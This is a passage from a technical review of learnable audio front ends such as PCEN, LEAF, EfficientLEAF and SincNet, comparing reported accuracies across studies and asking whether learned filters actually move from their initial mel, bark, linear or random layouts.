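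| α | how strongly PCEN evens out volume, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely) | 0.98 |
| δ | an offset that keeps small values from varying too much | 2 |
| r | how strongly PCEN compresses large values | 0.5 |
| ε | a tiny constant that prevents division by zero | 0.000001 |

If a fan produces a steady energy of 1 in some band, the running average is also 1, and with the values in the table the output is √3 − √2, or about 0.32. A fan with 100 times the energy raises the output only to 0.35, whereas a natural logarithm would rise by 4.6. If a bird call suddenly raises the energy from 1 to 10, the running average at first reaches only about 1.2, so the output jumps to 1.8. If the call continued, the average would catch up within a second or two and the output would fall to about 0.33.

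PCEN therefore emphasises the start of a sound and suppresses steady background noise. According to *Robust sound event detection in bioacoustic sensor networks* (2019), the division suppresses the noise, and the compression that follows reduces differences in loudness between the sounds of interest.

Wang and colleagues tested PCEN on recordings from a car. At one false alarm per ten hours, the share of keywords missed was about 14 percentage points lower with fixed PCEN than with a log-mel front end. Learning the parameters separately for each band improved the results further. LEAF also learns the smoothing coefficient s for each band, for a total of seven learned parameters per filter, or 280 for 40 filters.

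These numbers have clear definitions, but their learned values can be hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues let training mix a slow and a fast running average, even-numbered bands gave more weight to the slow one and odd-numbered bands to the fast one, an alternation that matches nothing in speech. They suspected that neighbouring bands carry similar information, so the network gained more by processing them differently.

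### Free filters in the same system

Zeghidour and colleagues first built their system with free filters, initialised as Gabor filters in an approximate mel filterbank. One problem was that training could make a filter's output louder either by enlarging its taps or through PCEN, which made training unstable. They solved this by scaling the taps of every filter to the same overall size.

There was no such fix for overfitting. The free version had 200 times as many filter parameters as the Gabor version, and after training its frequency responses were spiky and spread widely over the spectrum. Some filters responded to negative frequencies, which the initial filters almost entirely excluded. Each Gabor filter still had one smooth peak, the only shape it can take.

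A spiky response isn't necessarily a sign of overfitting, though. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) describes free filters trained to recognise individual ships. Some became short waves that fade at both ends, much like Gabor filters. Others became comb detectors, which, unlike a single Gabor filter, respond to several regularly spaced frequencies at once. The study includes no Gabor version for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the combs helped.

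### Eight tasks, four front ends

For the main comparison, Zeghidour and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of task and front end. The back end was always EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with about four million parameters, which received the grid of energies as an image. They trained on random one-second excerpts and classified longer recordings by averaging the outputs over all the seconds. The free filters come from an earlier design, also by Zeghidour, that starts as an approximate mel filterbank. The table gives accuracy in percent.

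| Task | Mel filterbank | Free filters | SincNet | LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic scenes | 99.2 | 99.5 | 96.7 | 99.1 |
| Birdsong detection | 78.6 | 80.9 | 78.0 | 81.4 |
| Emotion in speech | 49.1 | 57.1 | 44.2 | 57.8 |
| Speaker (VoxCeleb) | 31.9 | 25.3 | 43.5 | 33.1 |
| Musical instrument | 72.0 | 70.0 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| Musical pitch | 91.5 | 91.3 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Spoken commands | 92.4 | 87.3 | 89.2 | 93.4 |
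| Language | 76.5 | 71.6 | 78.9 | 86.0 |
| Average | 73.9 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

SincNet's results vary the most. It was by far the best at telling apart the 1,251 speakers in VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews, which fits its original purpose. But it did worse than the mel filterbank on six of the eight tasks, and made almost twice as many errors on musical pitch. A front end that identifies speakers well may therefore do poorly on other sounds, even on a task as closely tied to frequency as naming a note.

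LEAF beat or roughly matched the mel filterbank on all eight tasks, with an average gain of three points. Most of that gain came from two tasks, emotion recognition (8.7 points) and language identification (9.5 points). The average gain on the other six was 0.9 points. The emotion test had only 820 recordings, so its accuracies are uncertain by about 2.4 points either way.

The pattern was even stronger when one model learned eight tasks at once, with LibriSpeech in place of VoxCeleb. LEAF averaged 79.3% accuracy and the mel filterbank 77.8%. The entire difference comes from the emotion and language tasks, since the gains and losses on the other six cancel out.

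### How much the learned filters contribute

LEAF differs from a log-mel spectrogram in its filters, its pooling and its use of PCEN. To separate the effects of these differences, Zeghidour and colleagues tested each filterbank with three kinds of compression and averaged the accuracy over the eight tasks. The LEAF row includes its learned pooling.

| Filterbank | Logarithm | PCEN | PCEN with learned s |
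|---|---|---|---|
| Mel | 73.9 | 76.4 | 76.0 |
| LEAF | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.9 |

Replacing the logarithm with PCEN on a fixed mel filterbank gains 2.5 of the three points. Replacing the mel filters with learned ones adds between zero and 0.9 points, depending on the compression, and each average is uncertain by about 0.8 points. The centre frequencies and bandwidths are the easiest numbers in LEAF to interpret, but they contribute little to its accuracy and hardly change from their mel initialisation.

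The learned filters and pooling made a clearer difference in noise. When Zeghidour and colleagues added random noise to spoken commands in both training and testing, LEAF's filters were much more accurate than mel filters when both used a logarithm. Replacing the logarithm with PCEN improved the mel filterbank even more, and the full LEAF was the most accurate.

They also tested LEAF on AudioSet, a collection of about 1.8 million clips labelled with 527 kinds of sound, and found that choosing it over a mel filterbank made little difference. The score is d-prime, which measures how well a model separates clips that contain a sound from clips that don't, with zero meaning chance. With EfficientNet-B0 as the back end, LEAF scored 2.63 and the mel filterbank 2.61, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. With a back end 20 times as large, the scores were 2.74 and 2.71, and another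 group had already published 2.73 with mel features.

SincNet scored only 2.48 with the smaller back end. Using the same kind of sinc filters with LEAF's pooling and PCEN raised its score to 2.58. Much of SincNet's weakness on general sounds therefore seems to come from the steps after the filters, as Coppieters de Gibson and Garner had suspected for speech.

### A retest on six tasks

Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022) designed *EfficientLEAF* to run faster than LEAF. The original applies all 401 taps of every filter at every sample, which is often unnecessary. A wide-band filter has a short bell curve, so most of its taps are nearly zero, and the output of a low-frequency filter changes too slowly to need computing 16,000 times per second. EfficientLEAF shortens the wide-band filters and computes the outputs of low-frequency filters less often.

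PCEN was another bottleneck because each value of its running average depends on the one before, so a graphics card can't compute all the time steps in parallel. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner replaced PCEN with an adjustable logarithm followed by two operations that can run in parallel. One subtracts the median of each band over the recording to remove steady noise, and the other rescales each band. They also kept a copy without the subtraction, because the subtraction helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

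They compared three front ends: LEAF, their fastest version of EfficientLEAF, and a fixed mel filterbank with a fixed form of the same new compression. Accuracies are percentages averaged over three runs, and the speed is for the front end alone during training.

| Task | LEAF | EfficientLEAF | Mel filterbank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 95.1 | 95.2 | 95.1 |
| Language | 91.5 | 86.6 | 85.6 |
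| Emotion in speech | 50.2 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Musical instrument | 69.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| Musical pitch | 92.2 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
| Bird species | 42.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |
| Average | 73.4 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| One-second examples per second | 250 | 9,251 | 85,367 |

Neither LEAF nor EfficientLEAF consistently beat the mel filterbank. LEAF was clearly more accurate than the filterbank on the language task but clearly less accurate on the emotion task. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner conclude in their paper's subtitle that EfficientLEAF is a faster front end "of questionable use".

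Excerpt length mattered much more on the bird recordings, where a given second often contains no bird. Training and testing on eight-second excerpts raised LEAF's accuracy from 42.3% to 71.9% and EfficientLEAF's from 42.9% to 72.2%.

### Why the two studies disagree

In the retest, the mel filterbank had better compression and a way to remove steady noise and even out its bands. Zeghidour and colleagues had mainly compared LEAF using PCEN with a mel filterbank using a plain logarithm, although their own ablation showed that mel with PCEN did almost as well as LEAF. The studies mostly agree when we compare only front ends with similar compression. EfficientLEAF beat the mel filterbank by 0.9 points on average, and in the original ablation the learned filters added between zero and 0.9 points.

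The training schedules also differed. Zeghidour and colleagues ran a million updates of 256 excerpts each at a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment). For the emotion dataset, with 5,146 training recordings, that is about 50,000 passes through the data. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner started with a learning rate ten times as high, lowered it whenever the model stopped improving on separate validation data, and then ended training. They say this improved every front end's results, and that their changes to training and compression together narrowed LEAF's advantage.

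The datasets also differed somewhat. The retest left out acoustic scenes and speakers and replaced birdsong detection with the harder task of naming 397 species. Even for shared datasets, Schlüter and Gutenbrunner could not reproduce the original division into training and test recordings, because Zeghidour and colleagues had not published it. The division can matter a lot. On the language task, LEAF beat the mel filterbank by about six points on the test recordings but lost by about six on the validation recordings. Either the models overfitted or the ranking depends on how the recordings are divided.

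The emotion results are just as unstable. LEAF scored 57.8% in the original study and 50.2% in the retest. Meng, Sethu and Ambikairajah (2024), in *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?*, got 41.1% with the same dataset and type of back end, though they used longer training excerpts and took their split of speakers into training and test groups from another paper. The three scores span almost 17 points, about twice LEAF's original advantage on the task. Meng and colleagues also tested LEAF with every front-end parameter frozen at its starting value. This version scored 44.0% on emotion, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points between runs. On spoken commands and language, it came within a point of the fully trained version.

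### What learning costs in computing time

On the graphics card in the retest, the mel filterbank was about 340 times as fast as LEAF and nine times as fast as EfficientLEAF. At those speeds, processing the 256 million excerpts in the original training schedule would take LEAF's front end about 12 days, EfficientLEAF eight hours and the mel filterbank 50 minutes. A developer can also compute mel features once and store them, which isn't possible with filters that change during training.

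EfficientLEAF's speed advantage over LEAF grows with excerpt length because LEAF's PCEN computes its average step by step. On eight-second excerpts, LEAF processed 27 per second and EfficientLEAF processed 1,053.

The fixed mel filterbank has meanwhile become faster. *MelT* (Camargo, 2026) rewrites it as a single matrix multiplication, the operation that AI chips perform best. This made it between 1.64 and 3.29 times as fast on hardware ranging from a phone chip to a data-centre processor. When Camargo used it as the front end for medium-sized and larger versions of the speech recogniser Whisper, without retraining them, error rates stayed statistically equivalent.

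### The back end and the task

Work from 2025 and 2026 makes LEAF's accuracy look even more dependent on the rest of the system. In *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?*, Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2025) trained LEAF on eight datasets with two back ends, EfficientNet-B0 and the smaller MobileNetV2. On environmental sounds, LEAF scored 51.2% with EfficientNet and 41.2% with MobileNet. On one set of spoken commands, the scores were 90.0% and 73.4%. Differences of this size make it hard to compare front ends across papers unless the papers use the same back end.

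Which front end is more accurate can depend on the back end. Maciejko replaced SincNet with LEAF in two detectors of synthetic speech. In RawNet2, the equal error rate fell from 4.13% to 3.81%. In RawGAT-ST, which was already more accurate, it rose from 1.78% to 2.41%. Maciejko reports 32 sinc filters for SincNet and 70 Gabor filters for LEAF in RawGAT-ST, so the number of filters, as well as their shape, may have contributed to the change.

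Learning PCEN can also lower accuracy. *Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-end for Robust Audio Signal Processing* (Meng, Sethu and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and learned PCEN while keeping LEAF's filters and pooling fixed. Learning PCEN raised accuracy by one percentage point or less on environmental sounds, music genres and emotion, but lowered it from 41.3% to 35.5% on VoxCeleb speakers.

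### Ship noise

Underwater recordings are a promising case for learned filters, because the mel scale imitates human hearing and was not designed for the sounds of engines or propellers. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (Elsborg, Vegge and Bhowmik, 2025) describes CATFISH, a classifier built on EfficientLEAF with 96 filters. It classifies one second of sound as a tug, a tanker, a cargo ship, a passenger ship or background noise alone. The recordings come from the Strait of Georgia in Canada, with ships up to four kilometres away.

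CATFISH reached 96.6% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for the earlier benchmark, which used fixed filters. The full model also uses water measurements such as temperature and salinity, and an attention mechanism that gives more weight to informative parts of the sound. Without these two additions, accuracy was 91.6%. Adding either one raised it above 96%.

Elsborg and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the trainable filters. But they did not train their own network with a fixed mel filterbank, and the benchmark used a different network. The 7.5-point difference between the benchmark and the basic version of CATFISH could therefore come from the back end or the training.

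They also examined which filters distinguish tugs from background noise. Roughly the lowest 60 of the 96 filters did so for ships within two kilometres, but only about the lowest ten did for ships up to four kilometres away. This makes physical sense because sound loses more of its high frequencies the farther it travels through water. The analysis helps explain what the model receives as input, although fixed filters might well show the same pattern.

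### Fixed filters with learned normalisation

If most of LEAF's benefit comes from PCEN, a model can keep its filters fixed and learn only the normalisation. *EdgeSpot* (2026) does this with mel features in a small keyword spotter, and reports that adding PCEN alone improved accuracy on recordings from a different source.

Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen (2026), in *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend*, tried a similar approach on children's speech. They replaced the log-mel input of the small version of Whisper with 80 fixed sinc filters, measured how the strength of each band changes over time, and applied PCEN with four learned numbers per band. After training on 136 hours of speech, the model had a word error rate of 11.08%, compared with 13.16% for log-mel input with the same training.

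Less than a fifth of that gain depended on learning PCEN. The fixed filters and the new way of measuring strength had already reduced the error to 11.99% with Whisper's own scaling. A standard normalisation of each band, with no learned parameters, reduced it to 11.47%.

Sinc filters also did better than Gabor filters here, with 11.08% against 11.71%, despite the theoretical advantages of the Gabor shape. However, the filters differ in width as well as shape, since each sinc band is about twice as wide as the corresponding Gabor band by Ahadzi and colleagues' formulas.

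The learned PCEN values were only partly interpretable. The strength of the volume control, α, was higher in the lowest and highest bands than in the middle bands, where the main resonances of speech lie. The smoothing value, s, varied erratically from band to band, and Ahadzi and colleagues suggest that many different settings work equally well.

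## Do learned filters move from where they start?

LEAF's filters start as an approximate mel filterbank and are still close to one after training. Zeghidour and colleagues plotted the centre frequencies after training on AudioSet and found that they differed from the mel filterbank's mainly at the two ends of the range. LEAF's lowest filter, for instance, was centred near 60 Hz, compared with 100 Hz in the mel filterbank. The researchers took the small changes as a sign that the mel scale is a strong starting point.

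That may be right, but if filters stay near their initialisation, their frequencies mostly reflect what the designer chose, which limits what anyone can learn from them.

Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023) tested this in *Learnable Frontends That Do Not Learn* by training the same front end from four starting filterbanks. If training finds the bands a task needs, all four should end up roughly alike.

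### Four starts and two tasks

The front end had 40 Gabor filters, built as in EfficientLEAF but followed by LEAF's original PCEN. One start used the mel scale and another used the bark scale. Both scales come from hearing research and give low frequencies narrower bands. The linear start spaced the filters evenly in hertz and made them all equally wide. For the random start, Anderson and colleagues drew 40 centre frequencies at random, sorted them, and made each filter wide enough to reach its neighbours. They intended this to be a poor start and used the same draw throughout.

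The first task was voice activity detection, or deciding which parts of a recording contain speech, using TIMIT sentences with added silence and background noise. The second was to identify which of 397 bird species was in a recording. Most of the energy in speech lies between about 300 and 3,400 Hz, while birds use roughly 800 to 8,000 Hz, so filters that adapt to their task should end up at different frequencies for the two tasks.

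For each starting point, they also trained a version with the filters frozen but PCEN and the back end still trainable. Comparing the two versions shows what learning the filters adds.

### The Jensen-Shannon distance

To measure how far a filter had moved, Anderson and colleagues treated its frequency response as a probability distribution. If we scale the response so that it adds up to one, each value is the share of the filter's response that falls at that frequency. Let P be the response before training, Q the response after it, and M the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon distance is then

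D(P‖M) = Σ P(f)·log₂(P(f) / M(f))

distance = √(½·D(P‖M) + ½·D(Q‖M))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The distance is 0 if the filter has not changed and 1 if its old and new responses don't overlap.

Suppose the spectrum has three bands and a filter initially responds equally to the lower two, so P is (½, ½, 0). Training moves the filter up one band, so Q is (0, ½, ½) and the average of P and Q, M, is (¼, ½, ¼). In the divergence of P from M, the lowest band contributes ½·log₂(2), which is ½, and the middle band contributes nothing because P and M are equal there. The divergence of Q from M is also ½, all of it from the highest band. The average of the two divergences is ½, and its square root gives a distance of about 0.71.

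When a Gabor filter moves slightly without changing width, the distance is the size of the move divided by the filter's width at half strength. A filter 100 Hz wide that moves by 10 Hz has a distance of 0.10, while one 1,000 Hz wide would have to move by 100 Hz to get the same value. The narrow low-frequency filters of a mel filterbank can therefore show sizeable distances after changes that are hard to see in a plot.

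The measure also compares each filter only with its own starting point. If two filters swapped places, both distances would be large, although the filterbank would still cover the same frequencies.

### How far the filters moved

The table gives the average distance over the 40 filters and the scores for frozen and learned filters. The speech score is F1, which combines missed speech and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. The bird score is accuracy in percent.

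| Start | Speech: distance | Frozen F1 | Learned F1 | Birds: distance | Frozen accuracy | Learned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.07 | 0.841 | 0.862 | 0.43 | 71.6 | 73.4 |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.30 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.826 | 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.802 | 0.807 | 0.51 | 68.1 | 71.5 |
| Log-mel spectrogram | – | 0.847 | – | – | 69.7 | – |

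The filters in the linear initialization are about 200 Hz wide. If their widths stayed the same, they moved by an average of about 14 Hz for speech (a distance of 0.07) and about 90 Hz for birds (0.43). Even the bird filterbanks kept their overall layout, except that the randomly initialized one became more evenly spaced.

Learning the filters improved these scores from every start, but filters that moved farther did not reliably improve them more. On speech detection, the filters with a random start moved the most but improved the score the least. The table also understates how well the ordinary log-mel spectrogram did on speech. Anderson and colleagues also report the chance that the model rates a moment of speech above a moment without speech, which was 0.881 with the log-mel spectrogram and 0.858 with the best version of LEAF.

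### A good start or a stuck search

The mel filters moved little on speech, which fits Zeghidour and colleagues' explanation that the mel scale was already good. However, the linear filters moved even less and finished with a slightly higher score. The two layouts are too different to both be the best. The back end can probably work with any reasonably even coverage of the spectrum, in which case moving the filters would do little to reduce the training loss.

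This doesn't explain why the random start led to an F1 of only 0.807 on speech detection, while three other starting arrangements of the same 40 filters led to about 0.86. Training from the random start did not find the better positions, so Anderson and colleagues suspect an optimisation problem. They argue that all four starts would lead to similar scores if the optimisation worked as intended. Like SincNet's cutoffs, these filters move only in small steps, so training can settle in a local minimum, where every small step makes the result worse.

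The bird results support them less clearly. The mel, bark and random starts scored within 0.3 points of one another, and only the linear start did better, with a lead of 1.6 points. That lead may be partly luck, because Anderson and colleagues give one score for each condition, without the variation between training runs.

### Forty identical filters

Milling, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran a broader version of this test in *A frequency analysis of filterbank initialisation and noise augmentation for LEAF*, with four tasks and three training runs per condition. They replaced the random start with a much harsher one, in which all 40 filters had a centre frequency of 684 Hz and a bandwidth of 420 Hz. The scores are average accuracies in percent, with every class weighted equally.

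| Start | Spoken commands | Emotion in speech | Acoustic scenes | Bird present or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 87.7 | 61.0 | 40.7 | 57.6 |
| Linear | 92.6 | 66.0 | 46.8 | 80.9 |
| Bark | 93.4 | 65.4 | 47.3 | 81.3 |
| Mel | 93.5 | 65.2 | 48.5 | 80.6 |

The three starts that cover the whole spectrum gave similar scores, and the centre frequencies of their filters hardly changed during training. The linear start had no general advantage here, which suggests that its lead in the earlier study was specific to those experiments.

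The identical filters did move, but not far enough. After training on the bird task, they still covered only frequencies below 1,000 Hz, although most of the range of birdsong is higher. The model scored 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same network reached about 81% when its filters covered the whole spectrum from the start, so moving the identical filters higher could have improved the score a lot. This is the clearest evidence that training can get stuck. Milling and colleagues note that the identical start converged more slowly and might improve with more training, but they don't expect it to catch up.

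Milling and colleagues then checked whether the filters would move toward the frequencies that carried information. They made ten versions of the spoken commands, each filtered to keep mainly one frequency band, and trained again from the same starting point. The filters spread out in much the same pattern every time. When the remaining band was centred at 246 Hz, some filters still moved above 1,000 Hz, where little sound should have remained. The filters also spread in the same way when the researchers instead added noise to the high or low frequencies.

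So even a filter that has moved a long way may not have moved towards anything useful. But the test by Milling and colleagues has a weakness, because they used second-order filters, which weaken frequencies gradually outside their band. Some faint speech probably remained there, and PCEN can amplify faint sounds. This might also explain why accuracy hardly depended on which band they kept. When Ravanelli and Bengio added noise to one band, SincNet's filters did move out of it.

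### Why a filter might get stuck

*AaSP* (Yamamoto and Okusa, 2025) offers a mathematical reason. Suppose the input is a single tone and a filter that picks it up would help training. The gradient for the filter's centre frequency depends on the slope of its frequency response at the tone. A Gabor filter's bell curve is steep near the centre and almost flat further out.

For a filter 100 Hz wide at half strength, the gradient is largest when the tone is about 42 Hz from the centre. At 200 Hz, the gradient is about 8,000 times smaller. LEAF squares its filters' output, so its gradient falls even faster. Real recordings have energy at many frequencies, so some gradient usually remains, but as with SincNet, it reflects only frequencies near the filter's centre.

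Yamamoto and Okusa recommend replacing the bell curve with a shape that falls off more slowly, and use one in their own model, which analyses spectrograms. They present the vanishing gradient as a hypothesis about LEAF and did not retrain LEAF with the new shape. The difficulty also arises outside filters. In *Sinusoidal Frequency Estimation by Gradient Descent*, Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2022) say that gradient descent often cannot find even the frequency of a sine wave, because the error has many local minima.

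A back end can compensate for poorly placed filters, so a cleaner test removes it. Lostanlen, Haider and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fitting Auditory Filterbanks with Multiresolution Neural Networks* by training filters to reproduce the output of a known filterbank. Gabor filters that started on the mel scale barely improved during training. Their final error in copying a model of the ear was 10.1, compared with 2.1 for unconstrained filters that started from random taps.

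Part of that gap comes from the shape of the filters, since the ear model's filters are asymmetric and Gabor filters can't be. But Lostanlen and colleagues also used a target made of sine waves under a smooth, symmetric hump, which is close to a Gabor shape. The Gabor filters still had about twice the error of the free filters (22.3 against 11.5), so their shape was probably not the main obstacle there.

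### Making the filters learn faster

While developing EfficientLEAF, Schlüter and Gutenbrunner saw that the front end's centre frequencies and bandwidths stayed near their starting values, so they tried giving it a higher learning rate. Some of its parameters then settled on new values, but classification accuracy fell.

They mention the trial only briefly and give no figures, and the result has more than one possible explanation. The starting positions may have been good, so moving the filters away from them did harm. Large steps may also have carried the filters to worse positions. Or the back end may have learned less well because its input kept changing during training. Small updates are not the whole problem, because larger ones did not lead to a better filterbank.

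### Training without labels

Filters moved further when the network had a different training objective. In *Learning neural audio features without supervision*, Yadav and Zeghidour (2022) trained SincNet and LEAF on AudioSet in two ways. The supervised network learned to predict each clip's labels. The self-supervised network saw no labels and learned to recognise whether two short excerpts came from the same clip. Yadav and Zeghidour then froze the self-supervised network and trained a single simple layer on top of it to recognise spoken commands.

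With labels, LEAF did best from the mel start, scoring 0.380, compared with 0.365 and 0.368 from two kinds of random start (higher is better, and 1 is perfect). Without labels, the random starts unexpectedly did at least as well as the mel start. The table gives percent accuracy on the spoken commands, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Front end | Mel start | Random, uniform | Random, truncated normal |
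|---|---|---|---|
| SincNet | 61.6 ± 2.8 | 64.5 ± 2.2 | 64.2 ± 3.6 |
| LEAF with fixed PCEN | 57.4 ± 3.2 | 62.5 ± 2.3 | 63.6 ± 2.8 |
| LEAF | 75.0 ± 1.2 | 76.1 ± 3.3 | 75.8 ± 0.4 |

Yadav and Zeghidour conclude that random starts are better for self-supervised training. For the full LEAF, the advantage is about one point, well within the variation between runs. When PCEN is fixed, the advantage is more convincing, at five or six points. Learning PCEN made a much larger difference than the choice of start. With PCEN fixed, LEAF from a mel start did worse than an ordinary mel filterbank, which scored 61.2%.

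LEAF's filters moved much further from the mel scale without labels than with them, and ended up spaced almost evenly in hertz. The task may explain this, because two excerpts from one clip share a microphone and background noise, which can leave traces at any frequency, including high ones that matter little for speech. SincNet's randomly started filters, however, ended training almost exactly where they began, so any advantage they had over filters started on the mel scale must have come mainly from their random starting positions.

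Yadav and Zeghidour describe the supervised filters inconsistently. In the introduction, they write that these filters converge to similar arrangements wherever they start, but in the analysis, they describe filters that stay on the scale they started on. The second description agrees with the other studies.

### Which parts of LEAF change

In a 2023 conference paper, Meng and colleagues trained LEAF to recognise spoken commands, emotion and language, and compared each part before and after training. The centre frequencies and bandwidths of the Gabor filters did not change appreciably on any of the three tasks, and neither did the smoothing filters that follow them. PCEN was the only part that clearly changed.

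*Learning Filterbanks from Raw Speech for Phone Recognition* (2017) reported a similar smoothing result earlier, for free filters. The learned smoothing was almost identical to its starting values. The paper also compared these filters with randomly initialised ones and concluded that initialisation matters.

The accuracies don't show that the useful learning in LEAF happens in PCEN. Meng and colleagues also trained versions in which only some parts could change.

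| What could change | Spoken commands | Emotion | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the front end | 94.8 ± 0.1 | 44.0 ± 8.6 | 91.7 ± 0.4 |
| PCEN only | 95.1 ± 0.2 | 39.7 ± 1.5 | 90.0 ± 2.1 |
| Filters and smoothing only | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 40.1 ± 1.3 | 95.1 ± 1.4 |
| Everything | 95.2 ± 0.3 | 41.1 ± 1.4 | 91.0 ± 0.6 |

Training PCEN alone gained 0.3 points on spoken commands and lowered the average on the other two tasks. The best result for language came from training the filters and smoothing while PCEN stayed frozen, which scored more than three points above the frozen front end. That gain is hard to reconcile with Meng and colleagues' suggestion that learning the filters does not help. Small changes in the filters may matter more than they appear to in a plot, or three runs may be too few to say.

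Adapting PCEN did help in noise. An emotion recogniser trained on clean speech did worse on noisy recordings, but adapting only its PCEN to a small set of them recovered part of the lost accuracy.

### Insects

Filters are more likely to move when trained on insect song, because much of it lies above 5,000 Hz, where mel bands are wide. In *Adaptive Representations of Sound for Automatic Insect Recognition*, Faiß and Stowell (2023) trained LEAF with 64 filters on crickets, grasshoppers and cicadas recorded at 44,100 samples per second. On their smallest dataset, with 32 species, several filters moved by thousands of hertz. The highest filter moved from 22,050 Hz to about 13,000 Hz.

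Yet the trained filters still lay close to the mel curve when Faiß and Stowell sorted them by frequency. Many filters had in effect swapped frequencies. A measure that tracks each filter individually would show a large change, even though the set as a whole covered the spectrum much as before. Faiß and Stowell suggest that a different starting scale might suit insect sounds better, since the learned filters may be only the best arrangement that training could reach from the mel scale.

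Faiß and Stowell also froze parts of LEAF on a set of 47 species. Median accuracy was 81% both for the full version and for one with PCEN frozen. When they froze the filters and smoothing and let PCEN learn, accuracy fell to 71%, below the 77% of an ordinary mel spectrogram. They conclude that the improvement came from adjusting the filters. But the version with frozen filters trained erratically and never settled, so its low score may reflect unstable PCEN rather than poor filters. Freezing PCEN as well would have separated the two explanations.

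### Checks before treating a band as a finding

A learned band should be treated as a fact about the task only if it appears from several different starting filterbanks. At least one of these should cover the spectrum poorly, because mel, bark and linear filterbanks all cover it and may all stay where they are. If a band near 3,000 Hz appears only in networks that started with one there, it comes from the designer's choice of starting filters. Repeated runs from the same start are also needed to measure how much the filters vary by chance.

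The study should also include a control in which the filters are frozen and everything else is trained in the same way, as in Coppieters de Gibson and Garner's test of SincNet with frozen cutoffs. If freezing the filters doesn't reduce performance, the model doesn't depend on what the filters learn in training. If performance drops a lot, the reader still needs to check that the frozen version trained properly.

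Finally, the study should measure how far the filters moved, both one by one and after sorting them by frequency. The Jensen-Shannon distance works for both, and the distance between repeated runs gives a baseline. A distance of 0.2 between a filter's start and end is weak evidence of meaningful movement if two runs from that start also end 0.2 apart.

Claims about learned bands are often based on less evidence than this. *SincQDR-VAD* (2025) describes a speech detector with 64 sinc filters and interprets a plot of their trained cutoffs as a frequency distribution optimised for detecting speech. In Anderson and colleagues' experiments on the same task, linear, bark and mel filterbanks each kept their own layout and detected speech about equally well, so a plot of any one of them after training could have been interpreted the same way.

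## Relaxing the constraint: free filters and filters that change with the input

Training barely changes LEAF's Gabor filters, which is one reason to loosen the constraint. Some researchers have let training set every tap freely, and others have kept the bandpass shape but let its width change with the input. Some have also added free filters to parametric ones.

### A free front end for telephone speech

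Vieting, Kannen and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a speech recogniser on Switchboard, 311 hours of telephone conversations sampled at 8,000 Hz. The recogniser's first layer has 150 free filters, each 16 milliseconds (128 taps) long. The layer computes each filter's output every 0.625 milliseconds and takes the absolute value, a rough measure of how strongly the filter responds.

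The second layer, called temporal integration, summarises how these responses change over time. It has five filters, each covering 25 milliseconds and moving forward 10 milliseconds at a time. One could learn to average the response while another picks out sudden onsets. Each filter runs over all 150 channels, so the front end outputs 750 numbers every 10 milliseconds, compared with 80 for the log-mel spectrogram. A root function then compresses large values, much as the logarithm does in log-mel features.

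This structure imitates a gammatone filterbank followed by smoothing. But all the taps start from random values, and nothing forces a filter to pass only one band.

### Why it overfits

With standard training, the free front end had a word error rate of 12.4% on the test recordings, compared with 11.5% for log-mel features. Its performance also dropped much more from training recordings to new ones, a sign of overfitting.

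The front end has about 21,000 parameters, but its 750 outputs enlarge a later layer from 1.3 million to 12.3 million parameters. This could cause some of the overfitting, although Vieting and colleagues did not test it separately. They focused on SpecAugment, a standard method that hides random blocks of the features during training so that the network can't depend too much on any one part.

SpecAugment suits a mel spectrogram because hiding eight neighbouring rows removes one continuous range of frequencies. Free filters have no particular order, so eight neighbouring channels may cover unrelated frequencies that other channels also pass. The masked outputs also contribute nothing to the filters' gradients, so the filters learn less from each example. Because there are trainable layers on both sides of the mask, training can also get around the mask by spreading information across channels.

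Vieting and colleagues instead hid blocks of an ordinary spectrogram, converted the result back to a waveform and gave that to the front end. Combined with hiding longer stretches of time, this cut the error on the development recordings from 13.2% to 12.6%. Sorting the filters by peak frequency before hiding neighbouring channels did not help, perhaps because some filters had wide or multiple passbands.

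They also randomly changed the tempo of the training speech to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the original, without changing its pitch. The table shows word error rates in percent. They used the development recordings to choose which version of each model to keep, so the test column is the fairer comparison.

| Front end | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel | standard | 12.8 | 11.5 |
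| Log-mel | tempo changes | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| Log-mel | tempo changes, spectrogram masking | 12.4 | 11.3 |
| Free filters | standard | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Free filters | tempo changes, spectrogram masking | 12.5 | 11.3 |

With both changes, the free filters perform almost as well as log-mel features, but their system has 11 million more parameters.

More training data may let free filters outperform constrained ones. Loweimi, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Phonetic Error Analysis of Raw Waveform Acoustic Models*, compared free filters, SincNet, its squared-sinc variant and filterbank features on TIMIT phones. When trained on TIMIT alone, filterbank features had the lowest error, at 14.1%, and free filters the highest, at 15.8%. After training first on a larger set of recordings of people reading newspaper text, the order reversed, with 12.3% for free filters, 12.5% for SincNet, 12.6% for squared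 sinc and 13.1% for filterbank features. TIMIT results vary between runs, so the differences between the three learned front ends are too small to rank them with confidence. But SincNet no longer had an advantage over free filters, as one would expect if that advantage came from a shortage of data.

### Reading the free filters

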